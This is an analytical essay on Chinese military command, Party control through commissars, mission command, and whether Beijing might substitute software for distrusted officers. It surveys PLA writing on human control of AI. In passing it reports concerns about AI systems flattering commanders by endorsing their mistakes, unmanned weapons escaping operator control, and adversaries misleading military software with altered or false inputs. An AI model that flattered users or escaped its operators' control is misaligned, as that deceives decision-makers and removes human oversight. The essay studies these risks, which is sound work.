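The US Air Force shows that a military can centralize command without party control. According to *Mission Command in Networked Forces* (Kikuchi, 2025), a study from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, the Air Force traces its preference for central control partly to the Battle of Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in 1943. There, ground commanders each controlled their own supporting aircraft, and the Americans used their airpower badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, they put the whole air campaign under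 a single commander. Central control made sense because aircraft were scarce and depended on one another. A bomber flying from the United States to the Middle East, for example, needs tankers and radar aircraft from other units.

The U.S. Air Force and Navy adopted mission command only after 2010, partly because they expected China or Russia to attack their communications. Units that had to wait for orders might then stop fighting. The PLA has the same incentive to delegate, since American forces have traditionally tried to disrupt an enemy's command system.

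Kikuchi adds that mission command depends on mutual trust, which requires competence on both sides. A commander who doesn't trust a subordinate's judgment tends to issue more detailed orders. If a PLA general believes that his brigade commanders suffer from the five incapables, he has a good nonpolitical reason to decide for them. A newsletter article, Vermilion China's *Top 3 Differences Between the US Military & the PLA*, gives another operational reason. Its writer thinks the PLA leaves most decisions to brigade commanders because more centralized plans let the whole force move faster. This is one practitioner's view, but it suggests that centralization isn't always slow.

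These explanations make it harder to infer from the PLA's centralization that the Party wants it centralized, but they don't explain why the PLA kept its commissars when it changed so much else. Lim (2024), a University of Tokyo working paper separate from Major Lim's article, compares the parts of the PLA that Xi reformed with the parts he left alone. The reforms streamlined wartime command, regrouped the missile forces and created new organizations for space and cyber operations, but left the party committee and commissar systems largely unchanged.

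Wortzel writes that there is no debate in China about whether to keep the commissars. A military interested only in speed would at least have considered dropping the commissar's signature from a brigade's plans. Inexperience may explain why a general distrusts a particular colonel, but it does not explain why a capable colonel must still share command. Better training should gradually reduce the distrust, but ending shared command would take a political decision. More than ten years after the slogan appeared, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues still see both dual command and micromanagement in the PLA. This doesn't settle whether inexperience or Party control matters more, because the PLA has had no war in which its officers could gain experience.

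### When the two officers get along

Requiring a second signature adds little delay if both officers would sign anyway. Lim notes that many political officers began their careers commanding small units, and that the navy requires its commissars to study naval operations and pass examinations. He cites a 2021 analysis of the air force's past commissars, which found that five had held senior command posts before taking the job and three later became air force commander. On a ship's bridge, two officers with similar training might agree in a few seconds.

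Lim also argues that most military decisions are not urgent and can benefit from a second opinion. He compares the commander and the commissar to a unit's father and mother, who may disagree but share the work of raising a child. He uses *Operation Red Sea*, a 2018 film that the PLA's navy co-produced, to show how the PLA would like the arrangement to work. In the film, the captain of a warship must decide whether to take rescued civilians to safety or wait for marines who are still ashore. The commissar takes him aside and reminds him how much the civilians' safety matters politically. The captain listens and then makes the decision himself. The film shows the navy's ideal, so it is not evidence of how often officers achieve it.

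The T2COM analysts credit political officers with noticing low morale early and making it harder for a commander to abuse his power. The analysts also have an interest in presenting the political officer system as a weakness, since they recommend that American forces try to provoke tension between commanders and political officers. They may still be right, but they don't describe any operation in which a disagreement between the two delayed a unit.

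Quick agreement is not always good, either. Lim warns that because the two officers share responsibility for a decision, one may accept it despite his doubts to keep the peace. On the beach, the commander and commissar might both privately want to fire at the bridge, yet each might suggest asking the group army first because neither wants to be the one who proposed abandoning the port. The tanks would still get across, and a report on the brigade would record a harmonious partnership.

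### What the PLA has tried

A few reports describe the PLA giving junior personnel more freedom to act. In a 2018 exercise reported in *PLA Daily*, trainee noncommissioned officers, the enlisted soldiers who lead small teams, ran a live missile launch. In earlier drills each trainee had followed an instructor's orders at a single position, but this time the trainees did every job in the firing unit, including that of the officer who controls the fire. An instructor still acted as overall commander, and the newspaper called the exercise a "baby step". It taught trainees how a whole unit works, but the launch was planned and they were not asked to decide whether to attack.

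The navy was similarly cautious with its captains. Senior officers called instructor captains went to sea with less experienced captains to guide them, which critics called a "baby-sitting" model. In April 2018 a destroyer flotilla commander agreed that captains should command independently, but wanted to move prudently and first work out detailed rules and a way to evaluate captains. The instructor captains were themselves naval officers, and the flotilla commander's concern was whether captains were ready.

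By 2025 the experiments had gone further. Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), an article about the RAND study, reports that mission command has appeared in special operations forces and on warships in distant waters. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who co-wrote the study, told Defense News that some units were also trying it in exercises, but that it was unclear how widely the PLA was adopting it. The RAND researchers expected the PLA to keep tight control of its nuclear, space and cyber forces even if it adopted mission command more widely.

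The division makes operational sense. A frigate thousands of kilometers from China may lose contact with headquarters or meet a situation that headquarters cannot see, while a nuclear missile brigade has little reason to improvise. The division also makes political sense, because Beijing keeps the tightest control over the weapons that could start the worst crisis. Beauchamp-Mustafaga described the advocates' position as decentralized execution while "retaining high levels of Party control when it matters".

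A Party leader who did not fear a coup could still reasonably keep control to avoid an accidental war. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues describe a possible future in which senior leaders embrace mission command but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates. Some units then perform well, while others exceed their authority and behave aggressively in a crisis.

The researchers also warn that frontline units might gain autonomy "in name only", because dual command and micromanagement would continue. A frigate's captain might have permission to act without asking Beijing but still have to persuade the ship's commissar. This benefits the Party, which can let the ship decide more for itself and still be represented when decisions are made. The commissar and the party committee sail with the crew, but they would not be aboard an unmanned boat on the same patrol.

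## Does distrust of officers extend to machines?

The second premise of the Party-control argument is that delegating a decision to a machine removes a person whom the Party chose, supervises and can punish. By this reasoning, an unmanned boat is a loss for the Party because it has no captain for a commissar to watch. But the Party supervises captains because it does not fully trust them, so it might welcome a boat without one.

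Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. It arises when a principal relies on an agent to do a job, but the agent wants something different and knows things the principal cannot see. A homeowner who pays a builder by the day has this problem if the builder wants to prolong the work and she cannot tell whether the wall needed rebuilding. She can check his references before hiring him, visit without warning or refuse to pay.

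The Party vets officers, puts commissars beside them and expels those who cross it. A machine has no career, no relatives in business and no friends in a rival faction, so it has no personal interests that could conflict with Beijing's. The Party would still have some reason to distrust a machine, though, because it may not know what the software will do in a situation that nobody has tested.

### One order, three ways to carry it out

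Suppose a theater command orders a unit to stop every ship that enters an area of sea around an island. The unit may fire at a ship's rudder only if the ship ignores two radio warnings. A tanker enters the area without answering. Its generators have failed, so it is drifting with no radio or engine.

The captain of a frigate on patrol may notice that a tanker is moving at exactly the speed of the current and, with the commissar's agreement, send a boat to look. Both then report what they did. The same freedom would allow a corrupt captain to let a smuggler pass, or an ambitious one to open fire to look decisive.

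Suppose the captain now has a program that compares each ship's track with thousands of earlier ones. It rates the tanker as a probable blockade runner and recommends firing. The captain can still send the boat, but the program has stored its recommendation. If he ignores it and the tanker turns out to be carrying weapons, his superiors will see that he overrode a warning. If he follows it and cripples a harmless ship, he can cite the recommendation in his defense. So even a captain who doubts the program has a reason to follow it.

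In the final case, a group of armed unmanned boats replaces the frigate. Staff officers ashore had engineers write the firing rule into the software before the boats sailed. The nearest boat transmits two warnings, waits the set time and fires. The shot punctures the tanker and oil spreads towards the island, although nobody has disobeyed an order.

| | Captain | Captain advised by software | Autonomous drone group |
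|---|---|---|---|
| Who has discretion? | The captain, with the commissar | The captain on paper, though the program's ranking narrows his choice | Nobody at sea; staff officers and engineers used theirs beforehand |
| Who set the limits? | The theater command, in its orders | The theater command, plus the engineers who built the program | The staff officers who chose the area and firing rule, and the engineers who coded them |
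| Who can disobey? | The captain and crew | The captain and crew, but the record will show it | Nobody aboard, but anyone with access to the software could change the limits |
| Whom can the Party punish? | The captain and the commissar | The same two, though the captain can blame the program | The people who wrote, approved or loaded the limits |
| What can the leadership see? | What the two officers report | Their reports and a log of advice and choices | A log of every action while the radio link works, but often not why the software classified a ship as it did |

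A captain advised by software has less freedom than one deciding alone, but the Party can still punish him. It also gets a record of each time he departed from a standard his superiors approved. Leaders who distrust captains may prefer this to letting either the captain or the machine decide alone. The second premise fails in this case, because the machine has taken over much of the decision without removing anyone.

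### Why a distrustful leadership might prefer machines

Robert Work, then the second-ranking official at the US Defense Department, made an early version of the substitution argument in a 2015 speech, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*. He offered a "hypothesis" that authoritarian regimes which see people as the weak link "will naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". He said he knew this because the Soviets had meant to completely automate their reconnaissance strike complex, a network linking sensors to precise long-range weapons.

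That is a single example, and it concerns a plan rather than a system in use. Work was thinking of a Russian general's remarks about robotic units when he made the prediction. All he said about China on this subject was that it was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. Elsewhere in the speech he praised Israel's Iron Dome, an air defense system whose software works out which incoming missiles will land on empty ground and lets them fall. He wanted American machines to handle other defenses that require reactions too fast for people. Democracies also automate for speed, so heavy automation in China would not by itself confirm that distrust was the cause.

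*Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, gives a political reason for the preference. Authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to repress the population, but people are corruptible, insincere and fickle. They also expect a share of the spoils. A ruler with autonomous weapons could intimidate them instead of buying their support. The post is about repression at home, where a machine will follow an order to fire on citizens that a soldier may refuse. Refusal is probably a smaller worry in a war at sea, so the argument applies only partly to the PLA.

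Wortzel thinks Xi would rather automate operational decisions than let officers interpret their orders. In his 2024 paper on mission command, he writes that political commissars, as well as commanders, soldiers and noncommissioned officers, must increasingly follow centrally directed orders and depend on automated decision-making. If he is right, software would narrow the discretion of the Party's own representatives. He expects the commissar system to clash both with automation and with officers who would prefer mission command.

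His evidence for what Xi wants is thin. When he writes that Xi wants leaders who use information technology to run military operations, he cites a 2014 report of CMC guidance on making training more realistic. He also describes AI as assisting decisions and, two sentences later, officers as depending on it. If Xi does want officers to use computers, he may simply want them to be better informed.

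The most recent version is *China's AI Arsenal*, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They had read thousands of PLA procurement requests. They write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. They think the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". American policy, by contrast, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The researchers fear that a PLA that relied too heavily on computer analysis could misread diplomatic signals and make unsound military decisions.

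"May be tempted" is a prediction. A request to buy planning software is better evidence of what the buyer wants the software to do than of why the buyer wants it. The software also advises a person, so it is similar to the example of the captain and his screen and far from the total automation that Work predicted.

Leaders could act on the same distrust without AI by bypassing intermediate commanders. The RAND study of mission command describes a future in which they do this more often, leading to "slow, more brittle PLA command", according to a passage quoted in Defense News. Software appeals partly because it might allow central control without the delay.

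How much a machine could help depends on what the leaders distrust. If they doubt their officers' loyalty, a program could help because it cannot join a faction. If they doubt their officers' competence, it helps only if it contains better knowledge of war than the officers have, and the PLA has little experience of war to learn from. Bresnick and colleagues note that the PLA lacks many of the data sets that military AI needs, such as classified images of foreign equipment and radar signatures. *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy*, published by the American think tank FPRI, describes wargames and predictive models as the PLA's substitute for combat, but warns that they lack the chaos of real combat. Simulations can teach a great deal, but people who have never fought a modern war have to write the rules for them.

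### A commission of two

On January 24, 2026, China's defense ministry announced that it was investigating Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, who ran its Joint Staff Department, the center of operational planning. Zhang was one of the few senior officers with combat experience, and many observers had considered him to be Xi's closest ally in the military.

The state removed both men from its version of the commission on August 28 (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). The Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies, settled their cases at a meeting on September 21, and Xinhua announced that the Party and the military had expelled them (*Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military*, 2026). Official documents accused them of forming "cliques and factions", of disloyalty and dishonesty towards the Party, and of corruption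 involving exceptionally large sums (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026).

Only two of the commission's seven members are left: Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, points out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) that two people cannot function as a party committee. He cites an estimate that permanent appointees hold barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts and interim appointees nearly half.

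Lim wrote in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee. He suggested that Xi might be delaying because he accepts the damage to readiness to secure loyalty, or because he thinks the commission is largely ceremonial now that he and his personal staff exercise its authority. A plenum in October promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but did not fill the seats. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) called him the commission's only remaining general, and Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* also counted two members after the meeting. In November, Reuters' *China's Politburo shrinks as graft crackdown spreads* still gave his title as vice-chairman.

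The purges make the substitution argument more plausible because they show that Xi distrusts even generals he promoted, but they don't show that he wants to replace them with software. He made intelligentization a goal in 2017, and the procurement requests that *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined date from 2023 and 2024, before Zhang and Liu fell. Xi has also responded by appointing other people. By August newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

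Nobody outside the leadership knows why Zhang and Liu fell. Some analysts think they clashed with Xi over how fast the PLA could learn to fight as a joint force. If so, planning software would appeal to Xi because it can't object to deadlines, whatever the quality of its plans. Lim reports that Joel Wuthnow expects the disruption to be temporary and worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders will have less standing to contradict Xi. By then the PLA might need software less to make up for weak officers, but Xi would hear fewer objections to relying on it.

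### Somebody still has to write the rules

Replacing captains with drones moves their discretion to other people. Engineers choose the examples from which the software learns to recognize an enemy ship, staff officers set the area and the firing rule, and technicians load the updates. Suppose that in a war the enemy disguises its missile boats as fishing boats and the drones let them pass. Somebody has to change the software quickly. If the change needs approval from the Central Military Commission, the drones may go on failing for days. But if an engineer at the naval base can make it alone, that engineer has more power than any captain had, since one change reaches every drone in the fleet.

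The Party might still like the exchange, because a few hundred engineers and staff officers on land are easier to vet and watch than thousands of officers at sea, and they have no crews who might follow them. But few political officers could read a software update and tell that an engineer had secretly widened a drone's target list, whereas a commissar on a frigate can see where its gun is pointing. The Party would need other engineers to check the work, and would then have to trust them. Even the Duck of Minerva post grants that rulers with autonomous weapons will need institutions staffed by people who expect something in return for their support.

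### Failures that loyalty cannot prevent

Vetting guards against people who mean harm, but it doesn't stop a program from mistaking a hospital ship for a troopship because its engineers never trained it on hospital ships, or an enemy from breaking into the drones' network. Wortzel warns that automated decision systems are vulnerable to electromagnetic attack and cyberattack. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Chinese experts also worry about whether the PLA can secure its networks, keep communicating in an intense war and develop trustworthy AI, and they appear to think its testing practices are too weak. Bresnick and colleagues found that some of the software the PLA wants relies on public data, so an adversary could mislead it without breaking in, by flooding social media with false signals.

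Software failures are also more likely than human ones to happen together. Suppose 20 captains patrol the closed area, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing something disastrous in a given week. If they act independently, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least one of them will, and practically no chance that all 20 will. If 20 drone groups run the same program instead, there might be a 1 percent chance each week that an enemy finds a way to trigger the same error in all of them. Over many years the two fleets would cause about the same number of disasters, but the drones' disasters would come rarely and 20 at a time.

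A leader should prefer the drones if he mostly fears embarrassing incidents, and the captains if he fears losing the whole fleet at once, provided the captains act independently. They may not, since officers in a faction might disobey together, and Zhang and Liu are accused of forming factions. If Xi fears factions more than hackers, the drones look safer.

### Somebody to blame

Another reply, made in a 2025 *PLA Daily* article, is that AI cannot settle who holds command authority because only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. The newspaper has repeated the point more often as its coverage of AI has grown. Lim concludes that the PLA has never publicly endorsed the substitution argument, and that if Xi is replacing commanders' judgment with software, he is imposing this on an institution that rejects it.

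But the newspaper is a poor guide to Xi's intentions. It belongs to the CMC, which he chairs, so he could presumably stop it from making the claim. He might also want officers to read the claim even if he planned to rely on software, because they would have little reason to help the software work if they expected it to replace them.

Responsibility also matters because the Party needs someone to blame when something goes wrong. If a captain cripples the drifting tanker, Beijing can apologize, dismiss him and say that he exceeded his orders. If drones do it within limits that a party committee approved, the fault lies with the committee, and it could extend to Xi if he approved the weapon himself. A cautious leadership therefore has reason to keep a captain responsible for firing, even if he accepts whatever the screen recommends.

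### Software built on frightened reports

Lim's most original objection applies even if Xi ignores *PLA Daily* and lets software replace his officers' judgment. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to send up only good news. A brigade commander whose landing craft are in poor repair, for example, might report them ready. Decision-support software relies on such reports, and engineers may also train it on old ones, so its plans can depend on craft that cannot sail. Xi may trust those plans more than a nervous colonel's word because a computer produced them.

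Suppose ten brigades each have 100 landing craft, of which 60 work, and each commander reports that 90 work. The software plans a first wave of 900 craft, but only 600 can sail. A general who knew these commanders might have cut their figures by a third. The software will make the same correction only if an engineer builds it in, which would mean putting in writing that PLA commanders exaggerate.

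FPRI made a similar argument in March 2025, warning that the Party's political filtering of intelligence could leave the PLA's AI with sanitized data and lead Beijing to overestimate its strength in a war over Taiwan. In a 2023 thesis, summarized in Air University's *PLA Organization and Command Culture*, Jiemin Hou blames a command culture that rejects contrary views and fills the PLA with "yes-men".

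The best evidence that false reporting happens comes from the leadership. Disciplinary regulations that the CMC issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". This does not show that the purges have made the lying worse, because units were already staging problems to impress their superiors in 2015, and a discipline campaign may frighten some liars into telling the truth. Among roughly 57,000 *PLA Daily* articles on AI, command and Party control, Lim found none that linked officers' fear of the purges to bad data for military AI. He does not claim to know whether the newspaper's writers have missed the connection or cannot print it. He argues that the second possibility is serious because a military that cannot discuss a problem in its own press will find it hard to fix.

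Lim limits the argument to software that depends on human reports, such as programs that draw on readiness, supply and personnel records. Software for choosing targets, recognizing objects in images or tracking submarines learns mostly from sensor data, so false reports affect it much less. An inflated readiness report, for example, would not change how a drone's software classifies a tanker. Corrupted reporting is therefore a weak objection to autonomous weapons but a strong one to the planning software that Bresnick and colleagues think might stand in for weak officers.

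Xi could take substitution a step further and try to solve the problem by collecting readiness data automatically, for example from sensors in engines, instead of relying on commanders' reports. But a satellite that counts the landing craft at a pier cannot tell which engines will start, and an officer who wants credit for training can leave an engine running all night. Sensor-based weapons could also enter service despite failing tests, if the officers who test them are afraid to report the failures.

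### The part of the premise that survives

Unlike software, an officer can notice what the planners missed and answer to the Party for what happens next. An autonomous weapon removes that officer, so the second premise holds for such weapons. But the Party loses much control only if the situation is likely to surprise the planners and a mistake would matter politically, as with a silent tanker near an island. When missiles are flying at a warship in the open sea, planners can foresee most of what matters, and the Party loses little control by letting the gun fire automatically. Decision-support systems leave the officer in place, so the premise fails for them, even if he has little real choice.

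A Party that reasoned this way would buy planning software eagerly and automate its defensive guns. It would hesitate most over armed drones in crowded waters, especially in a crisis short of war, and would insist on approving changes to the drones' software. PLA rules on who may change that software would be better evidence of such reasoning than statements about keeping humans in the loop.

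## What Chinese military writing gives as its reasons for human control

Armies tend not to publish their rules on who may change a drone's software. Sam Bresnick of CSET noted in 2024 that the PLA had not even released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare. But Chinese officers and defense scholars publish thousands of articles about AI, and many insist that a human must make the final decision. According to the Party-control argument, the Party's fear of losing control is an important reason they insist on this. If so, one would expect some of the writers to mention it.

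### 145,000 articles from one newspaper

Lim, the political scientist who doubts that Xi can replace his commanders with software, searched *PLA Daily* for reasons to keep humans in control. He collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026, of which about 57,000 deal with AI, command or Party control. He searched the full text of each article for Chinese keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as defending the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine, typically in phrases such as "the commander decides" and "humans bear final responsibility". Lim did not sort the articles by hand or use an automated classifier. He warns that his numbers show how often the newspaper frames the subject in certain ways and do not amount to a close reading of each article.

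The number of articles defending the commander's authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. Lim concludes that the newspaper repeats this message with increasing frequency, which is true of the raw numbers, but its coverage of AI also grew. Articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose 2.6-fold, from 967 to 2,513, and those that linked AI to command roughly tripled.

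*PLA Daily* printed 153 articles defending the commander in 2025. It would have printed about 135 if it had made the point in a constant share of its articles on AI and command, but that estimate relies on the rounded figure "roughly tripled", so the true gap could be smaller or larger than 18. As a share of all articles mentioning AI, those defending the commander rose from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. The newspaper therefore kept up its assurances as its coverage of AI grew, but made them only slightly more often relative to that coverage.

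Lim also found the writers arguing that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. They refer to the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command well over 20 times as often as to Party leadership or political control.

### What 20 to 1 measures

Lim's ratio is less decisive than it looks, because Lim doesn't compare it with the ratio in articles on other military subjects. An article about who makes decisions in battle can hardly avoid the word "commander", but it can easily avoid mentioning the Party. If articles about artillery training also used operational language 20 times as often as political language, Lim's ratio would only reflect how PLA officers write about fighting in general, not how they write about AI in particular. If the ratio for artillery training were 3 to 1, it would be striking that articles on AI so rarely mention the Party.

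Lim is cautious because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the Chinese military. An officer who writes that no algorithm can replace a commander is also defending the standing of officers, and Lim points out that the officer may be defending it against political actors as well as algorithms. If Xi wanted to run operations through his own staff and their software, insisting that the commander decides would be a polite way to object. The demand for human control would then be political, but it would be meant to limit the leader's control rather than protect it.

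Asia Society's *PLA Watch 24* (2026), a review of the Chinese military press, makes the two kinds of language even harder to separate. Its analysts think the PLA increasingly treats professional competence and institutional responsibility as parts of political reliability. If an officer proves his loyalty by being good at his job, a sentence about a commander's judgment is partly about loyalty. The point is fair, but it would apply equally to an article about engine maintenance, so it doesn't show that writers on AI have Party control in mind.

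Counting articles in *PLA Daily* also cannot show what officers privately believe, because nothing appears there without authorization. Lim therefore treats the articles only as evidence of the position the military has committed itself to.

### People over weapons

Kevin Pollpeter and Amanda Kerrigan read a much smaller group of articles closely instead of counting phrases. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, studied 52 articles from six Chinese outlets, all from the three years after Xi called for intelligentization in October 2017. More than two-thirds came from *PLA Daily*. (The two analysts work for CNA, an American research organization unrelated to the Singaporean broadcaster of the same name.)

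Most of the writers thought people would stay in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level, but would have only limited control over machines in tactical combat. They argued that people would still have to design, build and manage the machines, and that war would still be a conflict between people, aimed at influencing a human enemy. They also thought machines could not match human ingenuity. One writer, Li Xu, accepted that autonomous systems might eventually be able to fight without human control, but thought only people could decide when and how to use them. He wrote that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race".

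Some of these writers referred directly to the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. Mao made this point in 1938, when his forces were much worse armed than the Japanese. Although the teaching is Party doctrine, it gives the Party-control argument little support, because it compares people with weapons and has little to do with whether Beijing or a colonel should make a decision. An army with no commissars could believe it, and the Party could keep full command of a drone swarm by setting its limits in advance, even if the swarm's success seemed to contradict the doctrine.

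Chinese military writers also use the Marxist canon to support different positions. The four officers who recommended mission command in 2022 quoted Friedrich Engels to show that people's bravery wins wars. In October 2026, a *PLA Daily* article on military intelligentization opened with Engels's remark that once armies put a technical advance to use, it changes how they fight, often against the will of their commanders. Writers can cite Engels whether they want to keep commanders in charge or push them to adapt faster, so the citation is weak evidence of motive.

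Among the 52 articles, a passage by Ma Rongsheng comes closest to giving a political reason for human control. Ma listed "indestructible political beliefs" with heroism and daring among the strengths that allow a weaker army to beat a stronger one. His point was that belief makes soldiers fight harder. Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer from this that political indoctrination, which the PLA has traditionally claimed as an advantage over its enemies, will count for less if machines do the fighting. Commissars might well worry about this, but the Chinese writers did not give it as a reason.

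A minority of the writers expected machines to take over. One of them, He Lei, thought autonomous systems would replace people in every role where they could. Yet none of the 52 articles suggested using AI to make up for weak officers, such as those with the "five incapables". The substitution and Party-control arguments therefore both rely on motives that foreign analysts propose but that do not appear in these texts.

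### Machines that nobody can fully test

The reason Chinese writers give in most detail is that AI does not work well enough. Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET examined 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, focusing on the 59 that discussed obstacles to using military AI. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defense industry wrote another 16.

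These authors wrote that current AI handles narrow tasks but reasons poorly about abstract ones. They worried that soldiers would either distrust recommendations that no one could explain or rely on them too much. They feared that an enemy could fool a neural network with specially altered inputs, and that a system might attack civilians or friendly troops. Some doubted that the PLA could ever fully evaluate an autonomous weapon, because nobody can test it in every situation it might meet. Scholars at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper, where software cannot learn from it.

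Many of the authors wanted AI to be "controllable". The dangers Bresnick reports them describing are accidents, escalation and harm to society, rather than a loss of Party control. He found that their doubts largely matched those of the US Defense Department, which has no comparable party control.

Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found the same worries in *PLA Daily*. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, examined all the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper printed in 2023, 132 of which discussed military uses of AI. Writers warned that unmanned weapons might escape their operators' control, that biased training data could cause malfunctions, and that combat might become too fast for political leaders to prevent escalation. Some wanted a human in the loop because AI has no ethics and does not understand the laws of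 war. Takagi thought these points resembled those in American articles.

Some of the articles also treat human superiority as temporary. Takagi reports one view that people will remain the supreme rulers of the battlefield until a technological "singularity" arrives. Other writers described three phases, starting with software that helps a commander to plan and ending with AI that dominates decisions in battle. They noted that AI had already beaten 90 percent of candidates in the American bar examination, and thought it might well surpass most commanders too, though a bar examination is weak evidence of ability to command in war. Such newspaper essays are not plans, but these writers expected the reasons for keeping people in charge to weaken as the software improved.

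Interest in the technical problems appears to have grown quickly, according to Lim's figures. *PLA Daily* printed nine articles linking AI to training data or data quality in 2018, 77 in 2025 and 71 in the first half of 2026. The annual number rose more than eightfold from 2018 to 2025, compared with 3.4-fold for articles defending the commander. The comparison is rough because the starting number is so small, but the increase fits an army that is beginning to build these systems and discovering their problems.

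### The commander and the flatterer

A *PLA Daily* article published on December 31, 2024 argued that AI could analyze data, run simulations and suggest actions, but that commanders should make the final decisions to guard against errors from systems whose workings nobody can see. It added that AI lacked originality, could not reflect on its own actions and could not take responsibility for them. The South China Morning Post summarized the article in a report that The Star carried as *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*.

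The writer preferred an arrangement in which "humans plan and AI executes". This ensures less human control than it seems to, because drones sent to hunt missile boats with no human in the loop would still be executing a human's plan. The writer also remarked that even autonomous missile defenses typically rely on human operators for final decisions. Yet in 2019, writers from the Academy of Military Science had argued in the same newspaper, *PLA Daily*, that AI should have command authority in missile defense because human reactions are too slow. Since the newspaper has printed both opinions, a single article can't be taken as the PLA's policy.

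In June 2026 *PLA Daily* warned about AI that flatters its user. Large language models tend to agree with the user and may endorse an obvious mistake instead of correcting it. According to Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the newspaper's writer called this a "severe threat" to the quality of command decisions. A commander who already favored landing at one beach might ask the program about it and get only reasons to land there. The writer feared miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

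The harms that Liu reports from flattering machines are all military, though the subject could be sensitive in an army whose officers have reasons to send up only good news. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in the Netherlands, made a similar case in an article described in the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men*, noting that the Dutch army is developing its own version of ChatGPT for wartime use. If the Dutch have the same concern without a ruling party in their chain of command, Party control isn't needed to explain the Chinese concern.

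### The same writers want faster kill chains

Articles about keeping people in charge appear alongside others urging the PLA to automate. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that *PLA Daily* called for faster adoption of AI in April 2026, after the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. In August Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* that algorithms should draw up the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. Other scholars in the same issue proposed improving how people and machines decide together, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, which relayed the story from Bloomberg.

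Wang, Lathrop and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025 for the RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their sources included 16 academic journals, *PLA Daily* and state television. They found that senior officers repeatedly discussed how to make parts of the kill chain more autonomous, and that *PLA Daily* published one or two articles a month on how AI could strengthen the kill chain.

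Two of these writers, Gao and Chen, belong to an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. They described a system that would assign targets to weapons much as a delivery app assigns orders to drivers. Commanders would issue a list of targets in real time instead of deciding in advance which weapon hits which target. Software would then compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and "autonomously" close the kill chain. A person would still choose the targets, but the software would give orders to units, which is the task the Party has most to lose by delegating. Gao and Chen evidently felt able to propose this in the CMC's newspaper.

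Wang and colleagues found little discussion of several problems that Western specialists often raise, such as escalation, political instability and AI systems that act outside human control. Takagi and Bresnick, by contrast, both report Chinese writers worrying about escalation and loss of control. The difference may come from the samples, since many of the RAND team's 16 journals are technical, with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, and the team could often read only abstracts. The team suggests that PLA researchers may be uninterested in these risks, discuss them in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts.

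Wang and colleagues also found no PLA article or report about developing "politically reliable" AI. This is surprising, because Chinese civilian authorities had issued several sets of rules on AI-generated content in the same period, including penalties for output that defames the PLA. If the Party feared that military software might escape its authority, PLA researchers would probably have studied the problem. The RAND team suggests that the PLA may assume any AI it uses is already politically sound, but adds that further research would be needed to confirm that it makes this assumption.

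A paper on how drones keep formation would not discuss political reliability even if it were the Party's main concern. The term might also mean nothing to engineers who build targeting programs, since those programs can't defame anyone. The absence of political reliability from the surveyed papers therefore counts against the Party-control argument, but less than it would if the researchers had surveyed journals of political work, where commissars write about their own concerns.

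### Which reasons would outlast better software

Chinese writers give several reasons for human control, so anyone making the Party-control argument has to show that it adds something to them. One way to tell the reasons apart is to ask what should happen to human control as AI improves.

Demands for human control did not fade between 2018 and 2025, although AI went from playing board games to writing computer programs and passing professional examinations. The share of AI articles in *PLA Daily* that defended the commander's authority even rose slightly. This is some evidence that, besides unreliable technology, there is a reason for human control that better software would not remove. The evidence is not strong, because few officers in 2018 had software that could take over a commander's decisions, and the question has become more pressing as AI has improved.

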